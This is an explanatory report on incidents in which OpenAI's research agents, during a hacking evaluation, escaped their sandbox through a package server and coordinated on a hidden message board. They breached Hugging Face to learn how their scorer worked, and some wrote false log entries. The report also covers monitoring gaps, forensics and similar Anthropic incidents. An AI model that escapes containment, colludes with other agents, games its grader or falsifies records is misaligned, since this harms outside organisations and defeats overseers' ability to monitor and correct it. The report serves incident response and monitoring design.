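| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents on the package server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't say |
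| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | OpenAI's on-call responders | Traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and an alert followed | OpenAI's incident responders | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Several security systems at Hugging Face produced signals | Hugging Face's security team, after a delay | Cut off the intruder, then published a notice on 16 July |
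| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual credential activity | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the test runs and investigated |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials turned up in preserved files | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | Linked the two investigations |

OpenAI already had most of the records it needed, including the agents' messages on its own server and stored transcripts of their work. After the incident, it used models to review millions of stored runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs for the main model involved.

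People had also read some of the records. The on-call responders who saw an alert about scanning in June worked out that the scanning came from ExploitGym and that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. Yet OpenAI reports that the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response in July, eight days later. What the team in May and the responders in June had learned apparently hadn't reached those leaders.

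OpenAI doesn't explain why the June responders let the test continue. One likely reason is that a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Once the responders had traced the scanning to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation for it and may have felt less urgency about checking whether the agents were scanning something outside the test. A company that regularly hires people to test its defences has the same problem, because its analysts learn to close any alert they can trace to the testers.

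In July, the agents' activity got more attention only after they used the package server so heavily that it stopped working. The people who went to repair it found accounts and software that nobody at OpenAI had set up. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and blocked the flaw they had found. They treated the incident as a server compromise, and the rebuild erased the agents' message board only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

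Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as OpenAI missing, and failing to act on, several warnings. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) puts more weight on the monitoring systems, which she calls inadequate because they did not alert the researchers running the test. Her description fits 8 to 19 July, when OpenAI reports no alerts. Axios's description fits June better, because the tool worked and people made the wrong decision. More telemetry would have helped with the lack of alerts in July, but it probably would not have changed the June decision.

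By design, many of the research runs signed in to the package server with the same credential, so its log also had the attribution problem of a finance log that lists only "svc-ai". OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. It doesn't say how much the credential had slowed its investigators.

### How the two companies found they had one incident

When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

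On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's access rights. They came from some of the agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Those systems had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no reason at that point to connect the alert with it.

While investigating, OpenAI's responders looked through files they had preserved from an outside storage account and found credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so during its own incident response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this reply as the moment of recognition. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

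The two companies' logs shared no common identifier, so the companies had to match them using a stolen credential. They could do this only because both had kept its exact value and someone asked about it. They made the link nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and three days after the companies were first in touch. Neither company states that Hugging Face had already found the server name on 17 July, but if it had, sending a short list of names and accounts with its reply might have allowed them to make the link that day.

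Dana's company would be in the same position if invoice-assistant got into a customer's system. The customer would have an address, a time and perhaps a credential, while the company would have a trace full of identifiers that mean nothing to outsiders. The company needs someone who can search its logs, including those from test systems, for a value that an outsider supplies.

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

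Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the attack to a system in which a language model sorts through security telemetry. The attack was apparent only when several signals were considered together.

Later accounts are less favorable to Hugging Face's monitoring. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of the company's security, including its SIEM, produced signals, but the alerts weren't given a high enough severity and nobody had a full view of the attack while it was under way. Tech Trenches' blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The accounts disagree about whether the system failed to connect the signals or to escalate them, but all are consistent with a useful alert reaching people late. The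 busiest day of the attack, 11 July, was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

SANS, which trains security staff, adds that the agents' early probing produced weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. It recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program would use, because they rarely trigger false alerts.

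While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had the unusual luck to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from the rented sandbox where they had worked, which belonged to neither company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the resulting timeline. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with Hugging Face's logs from the servers that process datasets. The agents' logs showed what they had tried to do, and the platform logs showed what had happened on the servers as a result.

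The work was very uneven, by noze's count:

| Day in July | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

On 11 July, that averaged one action every 11 seconds over 24 hours. An analyst who spent a minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face instead had AI agents read the whole log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It does not give their error rate.

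Parts of the logs were also hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their data, so a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators later identified in the logs. SANS adds that the logged events were full of the agents' musings and of test code that resembled malicious software, so the investigators had to separate real damage from noise.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with AI models rented from other companies, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safety rules blocked many of the requests, because an investigator who submits attack commands looks much like an attacker. Zhang and colleagues could count similar refusals in their experiment as alarms, but an investigator needs an answer. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials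 in-house. It could do this quickly because hosting models is its business. Most companies would have to arrange it beforehand, and a sensible test is to give the chosen model the log of an old attack and see whether it will read it.

Some of the most valuable findings were about what the agents had not done. Hugging Face concluded that they had opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to the tests. Network records ruled out a bulk copy of an internal database, and the published software still matched its expected hashes. Customers are usually more interested in findings like these than in the details of the attack, but a company can reach them only if the relevant log is complete.

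### What the outside investigators could read

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, about 1,200 had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

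Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer judged them. Hugging Face, which had logs of actions, had reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, since they did copy files containing solutions. Action logs alone would have supported the wrong motive and perhaps the wrong remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for looking.

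Wijk and colleagues found some false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This discrepancy is a practical reason to keep a second, independent log, as Dai and colleagues tested.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators needed several attempts to get a nearly complete set of records. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. They went back in early August to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August for a fuller collection, after pointing out gaps in the earlier one. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing at the end. The records contained far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they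 describe as often unreliable. This analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response, so Wijk and colleagues can't confirm the account of who noticed what before July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

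The companies chose what else to release, and when. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, executives at other AI companies were pressing for details, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part. Forlini notes that it leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains far less raw technical evidence than Hugging Face's timeline. Outsiders may not be able to insist on more, because the model that did most of the work was never for sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model.

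### When the gateway is the weak point

OpenAI had installed the package server as a safeguard. All sandbox requests for software went through this one server, which OpenAI controlled, instead of going directly to the public internet. Mishra and Sharad's gateway for tool calls relies on the same idea, as does a central collector for telemetry.

The package server attracted the agents for the same reasons it was useful to OpenAI. Every sandbox could reach it, it could reach the internet, and it stored files. Flaws in the server therefore let the agents reach the internet from their sandboxes and communicate with each other. Tech Trenches reports that the next release of Artifactory fixed nine flaws, three of which an OpenAI researcher had helped report. OpenAI had tightened the server's settings after the outage, but the agents found other flaws within days, and in late July OpenAI removed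 the server from that environment.

A gateway that relays every tool call, or a collector that holds everyone's prompts, also has many clients, wide network access and a store of sensitive text. Artifactory isn't a logging product, though, and the incident doesn't show that logging gateways are generally unsafe. Dana's company could limit the damage by giving each agent its own credential for the gateway, restricting the addresses the gateway can contact, and sending the gateway's own logs to a machine the gateway can't alter. It should also decide in advance whether the agents stop when the gateway is down or carry on unrecorded.

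### Three incidents in old test runs

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and apparently found out only because Anthropic had stored the transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the victim detected the attack before the developer learned of it.

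By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. That matters because the method, a search of old transcripts, works best when the models have left an honest record. The four do not include a further incident that UK government testers reported.

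Anthropic's search is more informative about how often incidents occur than the reports on Hugging Face. A report on one incident can establish how a failure came about, for example that responders understood an alert and let the test continue. It can't show how common such failures are, because companies don't publish reports about the alerts they handled well and may not publish one about every alert they handled badly. Anthropic's search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 47,000. That rate describes Anthropic's tests, so a company whose agents chase invoices can't apply it to its own work. The rate would also be higher if the search missed any incidents.

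### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical report lists the changes the company had made or was still building as of late August. OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring from coding to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It is also setting a common minimum for monitoring across its research systems, adding sensors to the machines, and planting decoys of the kind SANS recommends.

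OpenAI is also changing how its staff respond to alerts. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the scanning was harmless. OpenAI is also defining which teams must take part in a response and who may stop a test. These definitions might have brought the observations from May and June to the people who needed them in July.

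OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this comparison already knowing what to look for, and it had used that knowledge to improve the monitors for its review of old runs. It also doesn't report how many false alarms the extended system produces. The coding monitor produces seven alerts a day, but that rate may not hold for research runs, where agents often try odd things.

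OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. By contrast, an internal team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and the tests were still running in July.
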